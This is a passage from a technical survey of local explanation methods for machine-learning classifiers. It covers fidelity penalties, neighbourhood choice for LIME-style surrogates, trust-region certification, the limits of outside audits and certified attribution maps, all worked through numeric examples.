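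The seventh dataset is almost perfectly linear, so all its errors were tiny. On the other six, neighbourhood fidelity improved by between 28% and 92%, and prediction error hardly changed. On the medical task of predicting deaths in hospital, accuracy was 83.0% without the penalty and 83.4% with it, while neighbourhood fidelity improved from 0.182 to 0.051. A strong enough penalty reduces accuracy. When Plumb and colleagues deliberately set it too high on a breast cancer dataset, accuracy fell from 99% to 92% and neighbourhood fidelity improved from 0.1 to 0.0035.

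These fidelity scores may reflect curvature less than they seem to. Plumb and colleagues measured fidelity with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but fitted LIME with its default settings, which weight samples with a kernel about 2.5 wide for the 11 housing features. LIME's average error in the small neighbourhood was almost the same as its error at the input (0.140 and 0.14 for housing). Most of the error therefore seems to come from a broad fit that misses the output at x.

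A user study gives more direct evidence that the explanations became more useful. Participants had to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, guided by LIME explanations. The 54 people in the final analysis needed 11.45 steps on average with the ordinary network and 8.00 with the ExpO network. Of these, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 found the ordinary network's more useful and 15 had no preference.

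ExpO improves explanations by changing the model, so it cannot help someone who has to explain a finished one. It may still justify assuming that the model it trains is simple or robust. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that without such an assumption, common explanations reveal nothing new about a function. For instance, the running example and the straight line 1 + x have the same value and slope at x = 0, so their gradient explanations are identical, but only the running example has a decision boundary at 0.8. A fidelity penalty makes such hidden bends less likely near the training data but does not rule them out.

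### When the model supplies its own explanation

Some networks produce an explanation as part of every prediction. An interpretable mesomorphic network computes a separate set of linear coefficients for each input and applies them to that input's features. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that these coefficients can be wrong even when the predictions are right. If the true function is x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (2, 4), the coefficients 7 and 0 give the same output, 14, as the correct coefficients 1 and 3.

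They therefore add a fidelity penalty, which requires the coefficients from one input to predict the network's output at nearby points. On a synthetic task with two features, the results for one test input were:

| | True value | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of feature 1 | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Slope of feature 2 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Test error of the network | 0.0100 (noise alone) | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

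Without the penalty, the network predicted almost perfectly, but its coefficients made both features look irrelevant. On seven real datasets, the penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.808 to 0.818. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The penalty improved the score on five datasets and lowered it on two. The clearer drop, from 0.787 to 0.752, was on a dataset with 1,636 features.

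Hammer and colleagues place the nearby points on lines between an input and other training examples of the same class. This keeps the points realistic, but few of them are likely to lie across a decision boundary, which limits what we can learn about attacks from this penalty.

### The neighbourhood decides the answer

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight common explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and plain gradients, all approximate the model locally with a simple function. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and the loss that measures the error. The paper also proves that no method can be best for all neighbourhoods (a "no free lunch" theorem).

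The running example shows why. The table gives the best line for each of three neighbourhoods of x = 0, and each line's mean squared error on all three.

| Fitted on | Line | Line reaches zero at | Error on ±0.5 | Error on ±1 | Error on ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 1 + x | −1 | 0 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ±1 | 0.625 + 0.0625x | −10 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 5.43 |
| ±2 | −0.69 − 0.90x | −0.77 | 3.15 | 2.35 | 2.47 |

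Each line is the best fit on its own neighbourhood, but the line for ±2 puts x = 0 in the wrong class. None of the lines reaches zero near x = 0.8, where the closest decision boundary lies.

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem with LIME. They trained a random forest on the half-moons data, 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, and compared its predictions with LIME's inside circles of increasing radius around three inputs. LIME agreed with the forest less well in small circles than in large ones, although a local explanation should fit best close to its input. For numerical data, LIME samples from the whole range of the dataset and only gives distant points less weight. Its lines at the three inputs therefore had similar slopes, which followed the overall shape of the data instead of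 the nearby boundary.

Laugel and colleagues tried a narrower kernel and a different centre. For the latter, they searched outwards from the input until they found a point of another class, then sampled around that point. The table shows each local model's average AUROC against the forest's predictions close to the input.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Centred on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
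| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The evaluation radius was 5% of the largest distance from the input to any other point, although the text gives 20% for half-moons. Narrowing the kernel was nearly enough on half-moons but made little difference on the four real datasets, where moving the centre helped much more.

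In the running example, fitting a line to the margin within 0.3 of the boundary at x = 0.8 gives 4 − 5x. The line is exact there and correctly shows that raising x leads to class B, but at x = 0 it predicts a margin of 4 instead of 1. A local model centred on the boundary can therefore describe where the classifier is vulnerable but fit badly at the input it is supposed to explain.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial attacks to find the boundary. It samples points near the input, attacks each one until its class changes, and then attacks the result until the class changes back. The two attacked points in each pair lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and a linear classifier fitted to all the pairs serves as the explanation. On 18 neural networks for tabular data, the version with PGD explained an average of 91% of the variation in the network's output near the input,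 compared with 50% for LIME. However, Khadka and colleagues tested each rival method on points from that method's own neighbourhood, so the scores describe different regions.

This kind of explanation also shares the attack's weaknesses. In the running example, a gradient-based attack started near x = 0 finds only the boundary at −1, so the explanation would indicate that raising x favours class A.

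### Local models that can bend

One can let the local model bend instead of choosing a neighbourhood where a straight line fits. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) does this with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which combine terms such as max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x) and choose the location t of each bend from the data. Its method, HF-LIME, samples directly from a ball around the input.

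The tests compared HF-LIME with LIME and LEMON across five datasets, three classifiers and six neighbourhood widths. LEMON samples in the same way as HF-LIME but fits a linear model. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Better sampling and a more flexible model therefore both helped. For a random forest on diabetes data, the errors in the smallest neighbourhood were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME.

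Shrestha and colleagues describe HF-LIME as the best in every setting, but their results include exceptions. For a neural network on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, the error was 0.228 for LEMON, 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.985 for LIME. LIME did worse than always predicting 0.5, which could never give an error above 0.5 because the classifier's output is a probability.

A better fit does not guarantee a better attribution. MARS can reproduce the running example exactly, as

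1.5 − max(0, 0.5 − x) − 5 max(0, x − 0.5).

This function shows both slopes and both decision boundaries. HF-LIME gets one number per feature by combining the coefficients of all the terms that contain it. Adding them here gives −6, which matches neither the slope of 1 at x = 0 nor the slope of −5 beyond the bend.

### Testing explanations on realistic inputs

Random noise around an input often produces points unlike any real data, and a local model may fit the classifier's behaviour there at the expense of its behaviour on real inputs. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, propose mirrored neighbourhood fidelity to avoid this. The ordinary measure takes the explanation of a real input and tests it at random points nearby. The mirrored version takes the explanations of random points x′ and tests them at a nearby real input x:

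MNF = E over x ~ D of E over x′ ~ N_x of [ (f(x) − e_x′(x))² ],

where D is the distribution of real data and e_x′ is the local model for x′.

They illustrate the difference with the function x₁ − βx₁x₂² and data in which x₂ is always 0. On real inputs the function equals x₁, so the right coefficient for x₁ is 1. But with standard normal noise around the origin, the linear model with the best ordinary fidelity has a coefficient of 1 − β, which is −9 if β = 10. Minimising mirrored fidelity instead gives a coefficient of 1.

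The mirrored version can hide a vulnerability for the same reason. Suppose this function is a classifier's margin, with β = 10. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 1, and changing x₂ by only 0.32 reduces it to zero, whereas x₁ alone would have to change by 1. An explanation fitted only to real inputs contains no information about x₂, because x₂ never varies in the data, but an attacker can change it.

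Li and colleagues also connect explainability to accuracy on new data. For a model with bounded outputs, they prove that, with high probability,

test error ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF + 4 × MNF on the training data + complexity term.

The complexity term is proportional to ρR ln m, where m is the number of training examples. R measures how easily the local models could fit random labels, and typically shrinks as 1/√m. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, and ranges from 1 if they all coincide to √m if they are completely separate. In an idealised case where each neighbourhood covers a fraction p of the data, ρ is 1/√p, so neighbourhoods that each cover 1% of the data give ρ = 10.

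Widening the neighbourhoods reduces ρ but usually increases the fidelity errors, so the bound is useful only for a model that simple local models can fit over fairly wide neighbourhoods. On several small regression datasets, Li and colleagues found widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 and the fidelity errors stayed low. For images, the neighbourhoods would barely overlap and the bound would give no useful limit. The bound also applies only to ordinary test error, not to error under attack.

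A second bound covers methods that fit explanations to a limited set of real examples. If the neighbourhoods are too narrow, each explanation depends on very few examples and may fail on new ones. In the experiments, widening the neighbourhoods always increased the error on the examples used for fitting, but it reduced the error on new examples over some range of widths.

### Attributions for whole regions

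A neighbourhood can also be so wide that an explanation gives credit to features that have no effect near the input. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that local Shapley values can do this even when the features are independent and the values are calculated exactly, and find the same fault in LIME. One of their examples has six features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The output is x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is at most 0, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise.

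For an input with a negative x₆, x₃ has no effect on the output. Shapley values still give it a share because they average over all the orders in which the features could become known. In half of these orders, x₃ becomes known before x₆, while there is still a 50% chance that x₆ is positive, so learning x₃ changes the expected output by x₃/2. In the other half it changes nothing, so its share is x₃/4. The same reasoning gives x₁ a share of 3x₁/4. If x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8, the shares are 0.15 and 0.2, so x₃ ranks above x₁ even though x₁ affects the output and x₃ does not.

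Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, which divides the data into regions where the same features matter. It trains one model with all the features and then one model for each feature left out, and records how much each omission increases the error on every example. It then groups examples with similar increases and uses the group's averages as the attribution for each member. For three synthetic functions, the table shows how often each method's top-ranked features were the ones that mattered.

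| Method | Piecewise linear | Non-linear | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Same method without regions | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |

These functions were built from separate regions, which favours R-LOCO, and the gap between the last two rows shows how much the results depend on finding the right regions. R-LOCO cannot separate the regions if the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, because omitting either feature increases the squared error equally on both sides. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording the direction of the error.

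Whether a feature counts as irrelevant also depends on how much the input can change. In the six-feature example, R-LOCO with the true regions gives the same attribution to an input with x₆ = −0.9 and to one with x₆ = −0.01. That attribution assigns no importance to x₃ or x₄, yet raising x₆ by slightly more than 0.01 would make the output for the second input depend entirely on those two features.

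## Trust regions and audits: over what region does an explanation hold?

Neighbourhood fidelity measures the average error of an explanation within a region chosen in advance. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) instead set a maximum acceptable error and look for the largest region in which the explanation's error never exceeds it. If the region is correct, a user can apply one explanation to every input inside it rather than computing a new one for each.

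### The largest box within a set error

Let x₀ be the input to explain, g the model's output and e the explanation, written as a function that predicts g. The trust region is the largest box around x₀, with the same half-width w in every direction, in which the error stays within a tolerance t:

max w such that |g(x) − e(x)| ≤ t whenever ‖x − x₀‖_∞ ≤ w.

Dhurandhar and colleagues define fidelity as 1 − |g(x) − e(x)| for outputs between 0 and 1. They mostly require a fidelity of at least 0.75, which means a tolerance of 0.25. The same definition works for margins.

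In the running example at x = 0, the error of the gradient explanation 1 + x is zero at the bend and grows to 0.25 at x = 0.54. The table compares this explanation with the two lines that had the lowest average errors from −1 to 1, one required to match the correct value at x = 0 and one without that requirement.

| Explanation | Mean squared error on ±1 | Half-width, tolerance 0.25 | Half-width, tolerance 1 |
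|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + x | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 1 + 0.0625x | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.625 + 0.0625x | 0.32 | none | 0.86 |

At the strict tolerance, the explanation with the worst average error has the widest trust region. The third line has no trust region, because its error at x = 0 is already 0.375. At the loose tolerance, the order reverses. The third line's trust region then includes x = 0.8, where the predicted class changes, although the line still gives a margin of 0.675 there.

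### Robustness as a constant explanation

Dhurandhar and colleagues briefly note that certifying robustness is a special case of their problem, in which the explanation is a constant function. If the explanation is just the predicted class, and the quality check is whether the classifier still assigns that class, then the half-width of the trust region is the minimum adversarial distortion in the l-infinity norm. One can also use margins, with a constant explanation equal to g(x₀) and a tolerance just below g(x₀). In the running example, the condition |g(x) − 1| < 1 holds up to x = 0.8, which is the correct distance. If the margin can more than double nearby, one should count only decreases as errors.

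A trust region for a linear explanation can also give a safe radius. Inside the region the true margin is at least e(x) − t. If the explanation has weights α, then e falls by at most r‖α‖₁ when every input number moves by at most r. The prediction therefore cannot change within

min( w, (e(x₀) − t)/‖α‖₁ ).

For the gradient explanation of the running example, the safe radius is 0.54, the smaller of 0.54 and 0.75. A tolerance of 0.43 gives the largest safe radius, 0.57. Both radii are below the true distance of 0.8.

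However, we can't judge vulnerability from the size of a trust region without also knowing the weights. The margin 1 + 100x, for example, is steep but linear, so its trust region is infinite.

### Regions with a guarantee

If the model has a known Lipschitz constant L, one can find part of the trust region without querying the model. Dhurandhar and colleagues assume that the explanation is linear with weights α and correct at x₀. At another point x, adding and subtracting the shared value g(x₀) = e(x₀) gives

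|g(x) − e(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(x₀)| + |e(x₀) − e(x)| ≤ (L + ‖α‖) ‖x − x₀‖.

The error therefore stays within the tolerance up to the distance

t / (‖α‖ + L).

With a constant explanation, ‖α‖ is zero. If the tolerance is the margin, the formula becomes g(x₀)/L, the safe radius of Hein and Andriushchenko.

The formula can greatly underestimate the radius because it adds the two slopes, even where they cancel out. On the interval from −1 to 1, the running example has L = 5, so the gradient explanation gets a radius of 0.25/6 = 0.042, and the line 1 + 0.0625x gets 0.049. Both radii are valid, but the line gets the larger one even though the gradient explanation holds over a wider region. Bounding the slope of the difference g − e avoids much of this underestimation. Within 0.5 of the input, that slope is 0 for the gradient explanation and 0.94 for the flatter line, which gives radii of 0.5 and 0.27.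 The true half-widths are 0.54 and 0.27.

The shape of the region matters more in high dimensions. If L refers to the l2 norm, the formula gives a ball. The corners of a d-dimensional box with half-width w lie w√d from its centre, so the largest box inside the ball has a half-width equal to the radius divided by √d, which is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest starting a search from this box.

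For ReLU networks, one can find a region in which the gradient explanation has no error at all. A hidden unit switches where its input z reaches zero. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that the largest l2 ball around an input in which no unit switches has the radius

min over hidden units of |z| / ‖∇z‖₂.

In the running example, this distance is |−0.5|/1 = 0.5. Croce and colleagues used the same distance to find safe radii. Lee and colleagues use it to make gradients stable, which they stress is a different goal from resisting adversarial examples, since a stable gradient can be large. Their method for boxes checks every corner, which is impossible in high dimensions. The dual norm avoids this check, because replacing ‖∇z‖₂ with ‖∇z‖₁ gives the half-width of the largest box instead of the radius of the ball.

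The calculation requires the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues compute these gradients exactly by running altered copies of the input through the network, about one for each number in the input. They also train networks to have larger linear regions. Maximising the radius directly makes training difficult, so they use a smoother penalty like that of a support vector machine. For large images they estimate this penalty from a random subset of the copies, which allows the method to run on a residual network for 299 × 299 colour photographs.

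### Searching with queries alone

Many people who receive explanations have no access to a model's gradients or Lipschitz constant. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore assume only that one can query the model and compute explanations. Their search, called Ecertify, works as follows:

1. Choose a half-width and test up to Q points in that box.
2. If every point meets the fidelity threshold, accept the box. Then double the half-width or, if an earlier failure has set a ceiling, move halfway towards the ceiling.
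3. If a point fails, look at how far it lies from x₀ in each coordinate. Set the ceiling to the smallest of these distances that exceeds the accepted half-width, and try the value halfway between the two.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, ten in the experiments, report the largest accepted box.

Each round tests only points outside the box already accepted. In the running example, the search for the gradient explanation starts at a half-width of 1. If it finds its failures near the edge of each box, it rejects 1, accepts 0.5, rejects 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and then accepts 0.531. Further rounds approach 0.54. The published implementation also stops when the next half-width is within 0.1/d of the accepted one, so with a single input (d = 1) it would return 0.5.

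There are three ways to choose the points. The uniform strategy spreads all Q points evenly over the region. The incremental strategy picks random centres and tests points clustered around them, with more centres and fewer points per centre in each pass. With Q = 1,000, it starts with 2 centres and 50 points around each, then uses 4 centres with 25 points each, and ends with 100 centres and one point each. The adaptive strategy also starts from random centres, but repeatedly drops the half with the highest fidelity nearby and uses its remaining queries around the others.

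Because all three strategies can miss the worst point, Dhurandhar and colleagues bound the probability of a serious miss. Let F be the share of the sampled region in which fidelity is within ε of its lowest value. A uniformly drawn point misses this part with probability 1 − F, and Q points all miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−QF). Hence

P(lowest sampled fidelity is within ε of the true lowest) ≥ 1 − exp(−QF).

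If a box breaks the threshold by at least ε, the search therefore accepts it with probability at most exp(−QF). For the other two strategies, F is the share of near-worst points around the best centre, and Q is the number of points tested there.

The chance that sampling misses the near-worst points depends on F, the fraction of the region they fill. If they fill 1% of it, 1,000 queries all miss them with a probability of less than 0.005%. If they fill one millionth, that probability rises to 99.9%. When the explanation is constant, the search becomes a random search for adversarial examples, and Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise rarely produces them. A sampled trust region can therefore be much too large in the cases that matter for security.

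More queries help only if F is not too small, and as Goodfellow's staircase showed, no finite number of queries can certify an arbitrary function. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this and aim only for approximate certification. They say they know of no robustness method that certifies an unmodified model from queries alone. Randomised smoothing also relies on queries, but it guarantees only the predictions of an averaged model. Sampling can estimate the probability that smoothing needs, because it is an ordinary frequency, whereas F depends on the lowest fidelity, which is unknown.

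### The test in 10,000 dimensions

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the search on a function whose trust region they could calculate. Near the origin, the output is the sum of the d inputs and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum. The error reaches 0.25 when the sum reaches 1 or −1. In a box of half-width w, the sum can be as large as dw, so the true half-width is 1/d. The table shows averages over ten runs with 10,000 queries per round. The last column shows results for a gradient-free optimisation toolbox, which they adapted for comparison by running it inside the same search.

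| Inputs | True half-width | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | Toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 | 0.000091 | 0.000094 | 0.000093 |

With 10,000 inputs, the uniform strategy took 5 seconds, the adaptive one 88, the incremental one 113 and the toolbox 4,385.

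Random sampling alone should not be able to do this. In a box slightly wider than 1/d, the error exceeds the tolerance only in two opposite corners, where nearly all inputs are near their upper limits or nearly all are near their lower limits. At a random point, the positive and negative inputs mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only w√(d/3), or about 58w for 10,000 inputs. Ten thousand uniform queries would usually find no violation until the half-width w reached about 0.0044, which is 44 times too large.

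The ceiling in step 3 is the likely explanation. If the search starts with a half-width of 1, almost any random point violates the threshold. The point's smallest coordinate is the smallest of 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages 1/10,001, so the first failure puts the ceiling close to 1/d. Later rounds only have to approach it. The appendix supports this explanation. When Dhurandhar and colleagues set the ceiling from the failed point's mean or largest coordinate instead, the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions. The variation between runs is also consistent with it. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the uniform strategy was between 0.003 and 0.005, and ten draws of the smallest of 100 random numbers would give a standard error of 0.003.

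So the close match in the table does not show that the samples reached the corners. Two further tests, with fidelity thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, could not reveal the problem either, because the explanation's slope changed with the threshold and the true half-width was again 1/d. A better test would keep the original explanation and use a tolerance of 0.025. The true half-width would then be 0.1/d, but the first ceiling would still be near 1/d. With 10,000 inputs, random points below that ceiling would have sums of about 0.006, far below the 0.1 needed for a violation, so the search would report a region roughly ten times too wide.

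The estimated guarantees are also unreliable. To estimate F, Dhurandhar and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the sampled fidelities. For 1,000 uniform queries and ε = 0.01, they report a probability bound of 1.000 for every number of inputs from 1 to 10,000. For 10 inputs and a box of the correct size, direct calculation gives an F of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the real bound is less than one in ten billion. A curve fitted to the samples cannot show how rare points are when no sample came near them. A second estimate, which uses extreme value theory as CLEVER does, gave much lower bounds of 0.24 for 10 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000.

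### Images and credit applications

The tests on real data covered five typical examples from each of four datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, heart arrhythmia records with 195 features, and HELOC, which contains home credit applications with 23 features. The image models were neural networks and the others were boosted decision trees. The strategies mostly converged to similar half-widths. Nobody knows the true half-widths for these examples, and all the strategies use the same ceiling rule, so their agreement is weak evidence that the regions are correct.

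LIME's trust regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP usually reproduces the model's output exactly at the explained input, while LIME gives up some accuracy there to fit a wider region. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity was 0.87 at the input itself but stayed above 0.75 over a wider region than SHAP's. LIME emphasised the average age of this applicant's accounts and the number of accounts in good standing, while SHAP emphasised an external risk score. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the input, so LIME had no trust region, although SHAP did. The three lines in the running example show the same trade-off, and the tolerance determines which explanation has the wider trust region.

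The image results are less informative about LIME, because Dhurandhar and colleagues reduced it to 10 samples per explanation on ImageNet to save time, which makes its explanations very rough.

On the credit data, they also checked whether the model's explanations are similar within a trust region. For 22 applicants, they compared the certified LIME explanation with new explanations for applicants inside and outside its region. The five most important features overlapped by 85% inside and 77% outside, and the rank correlations were 0.74 and 0.61. Both differences are modest but larger than the sampling error.

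Reusing certified explanations for other applicants took less than 20% of the queries that LIME would need to explain each applicant separately. However, this saving depends on a generous definition of being inside a region. An applicant counted as covered if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell within the region, whatever the values of the other features. Average fidelity for covered applicants was still above 0.75. When 80% of the features had to fall within the region, the regions covered almost no other applicants, although the training set contained nearly 7,000.

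### What an outside auditor can check

If an explanation's region contains almost no other real inputs, people without access to the model have little to check the explanation against. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study this problem for a company that uses a classifier to screen job applicants. The company explains each decision but has an incentive to make its decisions look fair. An auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their information, sees a random sample of inputs, decisions and explanations, but can't choose other inputs to test.

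An explanation here consists of a region R_x around the input x and a simple classifier g_x that should match the real classifier f in that region. Gradient explanations and LIME roughly fit this description, with a linear g_x. SHAP doesn't, because it specifies neither a region nor a local classifier. The local loss of an explanation is its error rate on real inputs in its region:

L(x) = P( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R_x ).

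The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate γ and wants to know what share of explanations reach or exceed it:

L_γ = P( L(x) ≥ γ ).

An average of the local losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The difficulty of the audit depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains.

The local loss is an average over real inputs, so it can be low even when the region contains adversarial examples. Suppose the inputs to the running example are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the region for x = 0 is the whole interval. The gradient explanation predicts class A throughout, but the classifier assigns class B above 0.8, so the local loss is 0.1. With γ = 0.15, the explanation is acceptable despite the adversarial examples in its region.

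To estimate the loss, an auditor needs several inputs from the same region. Suppose every explanation predicts class A. In one case, 10% of the inputs in each region belong to class B. In another, half the regions have no class B inputs, and in the other half 20% of the inputs belong to class B. With γ = 0.15, the loss is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An auditor who sees one input from each region finds that 10% of them belong to class B in both cases, and so can't tell the cases apart.

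Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extend this idea to larger numbers of inputs per region. If the auditor wants to estimate the loss to within 0.01, and allows a 1% error in the threshold γ, they can construct two kinds of classifier that look identical to anyone who sees fewer than 24 inputs from each region. They prove that for almost any data distribution and any auditor, there are a classifier and explanations for which the audit fails at least a third of the time, if the number of inputs is at most

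1 / ( 2592 ε λ^(1 − 8ε) ),

where ε is the larger of the two permitted errors and must be below 1/48. The proof also assumes that λ is smaller than the square of the permitted error in the loss. For small ε, the required number of inputs thus grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The explanations in the proof are as simple as possible, since each predicts the same class throughout a box.

A straightforward audit works when the regions are large. The auditor sets some of the inputs aside, counts how many of the remaining ones fall in each of their regions, and uses those to estimate the local losses. Up to logarithmic factors, this requires

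1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

inputs, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in γ and ε₂ the permitted error in the loss. Suppose every region contains at least 10% of the data, γ is 0.2, and the auditor accepts errors of ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.1 with 95% confidence. With the constants from the proof, about 117,000 decisions are enough. That is feasible for a large lender, but the required precision is low and the regions are very wide.

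Realistic regions may be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the middle sphere forms one class. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a share 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of input dimensions. A ball large enough to contain more data includes too much curvature for a linear boundary to fit well. With 20 dimensions the share is less than one billionth, and at ε = 0.01 the lower bound implies that an audit would need more than 8.4 million decisions. With 784 dimensions the share is below 10⁻³⁷³.

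The spheres are an extreme case because, with 20 inputs, the outer sphere is less than a millionth of its radius from the middle one, so a tiny change in an input alters its class. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image datasets are much farther apart. For real images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rely on the plausible argument that a linear model fitted around one photograph would rarely work for another. The credit data support the same conclusion with only 23 features, but one dataset is not enough to establish how fast the regions shrink.

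Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, had reached a similar conclusion for explanations that several inputs can share, such as "contains a zebra". They call an explanation system consistent if inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction. It is sufficient if all inputs to which an explanation applies receive the same prediction, including those that received a different explanation. They prove that no audit can verify these properties unless many inputs share each explanation. If every input has its own explanation, the system is trivially consistent. A gradient without an offset can be inconsistent. In the running example, the slope is 1 at both x = −1.5 and x = 0, but the classifier assigns the first to class B and the second to class A.

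Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that meaningful audits require more access to the model. An auditor who could submit chosen inputs could draw points directly from an explanation's region, and 185 of them would be enough to estimate its average error rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region. This error rate would match the local loss only if the points resembled real inputs. Finding the worst error in the region would still be as hard as in the trust-region search.

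### Short explanations with a bound on their error

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove a limit on an average error instead of the worst case. They convert the input into d yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1. They then look for a linear explanation w that uses at most k of these features and satisfies w·x = f(x), where f(x) is the model's prediction. In their example, a model gives a borrower an interest rate of 8%, to which a low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11.

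An explanation's error over random inputs z near x can be measured in two ways. The fidelity error is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))², which is neighbourhood fidelity on a different scale. The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those inputs for which the explanation gives the same value as for x. It measures how differently the model treats inputs that the explanation doesn't distinguish from x. Minimising the relevance error exactly is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, which puts it well beyond current exact solvers.

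However, the fidelity error limits it. Each feature that differs from x reduces the probability of drawing z by a factor of e^(−σ), so a larger σ keeps the samples closer to x. The k features in the explanation all stay the same with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and whenever they do, w·z = w·x = f(x). On every input with w·z = f(x), the two squared errors are identical. The fidelity error is therefore at least the relevance error times the probability of such an input, which gives

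relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

With k = 5 and σ = 3, each feature has about a 5% chance of changing, and the factor is only 1.28. With σ = 0, every combination of features is equally likely and the factor rises to 32, so the bound is useful only for fairly local explanations.

Koriche and colleagues compute the explanations with either an exact solver or a faster approximate method. Both had lower relevance errors than LIME across the settings they tried. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, but only because it did not have to reproduce the prediction at x. The guarantee covers a probability distribution, so it allows rare exceptions. In a yes-or-no decision, a relevance error of 2% means that 2% of the matching inputs receive the opposite answer, and an attacker could search for one.

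### Certified pixels

One can also certify that an explanation stays the same when the input changes, whether or not the explanation fits the classifier. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) do this for individual pixels. They label the top K% of pixels in an attribution map as important and the rest as unimportant, then repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the image. They certify a pixel if these samples show, with 99.9% confidence, that it would have the same label in more than a share τ of all noisy copies. Randomised smoothing then guarantees that the pixel's label in the smoothed map stays the same if the image changes by an l2 distance of less than σΦ⁻¹(τ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, this distance is 0.10, which is small for a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and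 the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, each value changes by about a fifteenth of one 8-bit brightness step.

Anani and colleagues applied certification to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients received almost no certificates for maps computed at the input layer. The most stable methods were RISE, which averages the classifier's responses to many random masks, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

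To check whether the certified pixels were also in the right place, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important for one class fell within that class's photograph. RISE and relevance propagation did well on this test too, and deleting their certified pixels sharply lowered the classifier's confidence. The extra tests were necessary because gradient maps computed at the final layer of ResNet-18 were among the most certifiable, yet they consisted of nearly the same grid pattern for every image and located the correct photograph no better than chance.

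## When the explanation changes but the prediction does not

An attacker can leave a classifier's answer alone and change the explanation that comes with it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks of this kind. They look for the perturbation δ that solves

max D( I(x), I(x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class,

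where I(x) is the explanation for input x and D measures how much two explanations differ.

### How the attacks work

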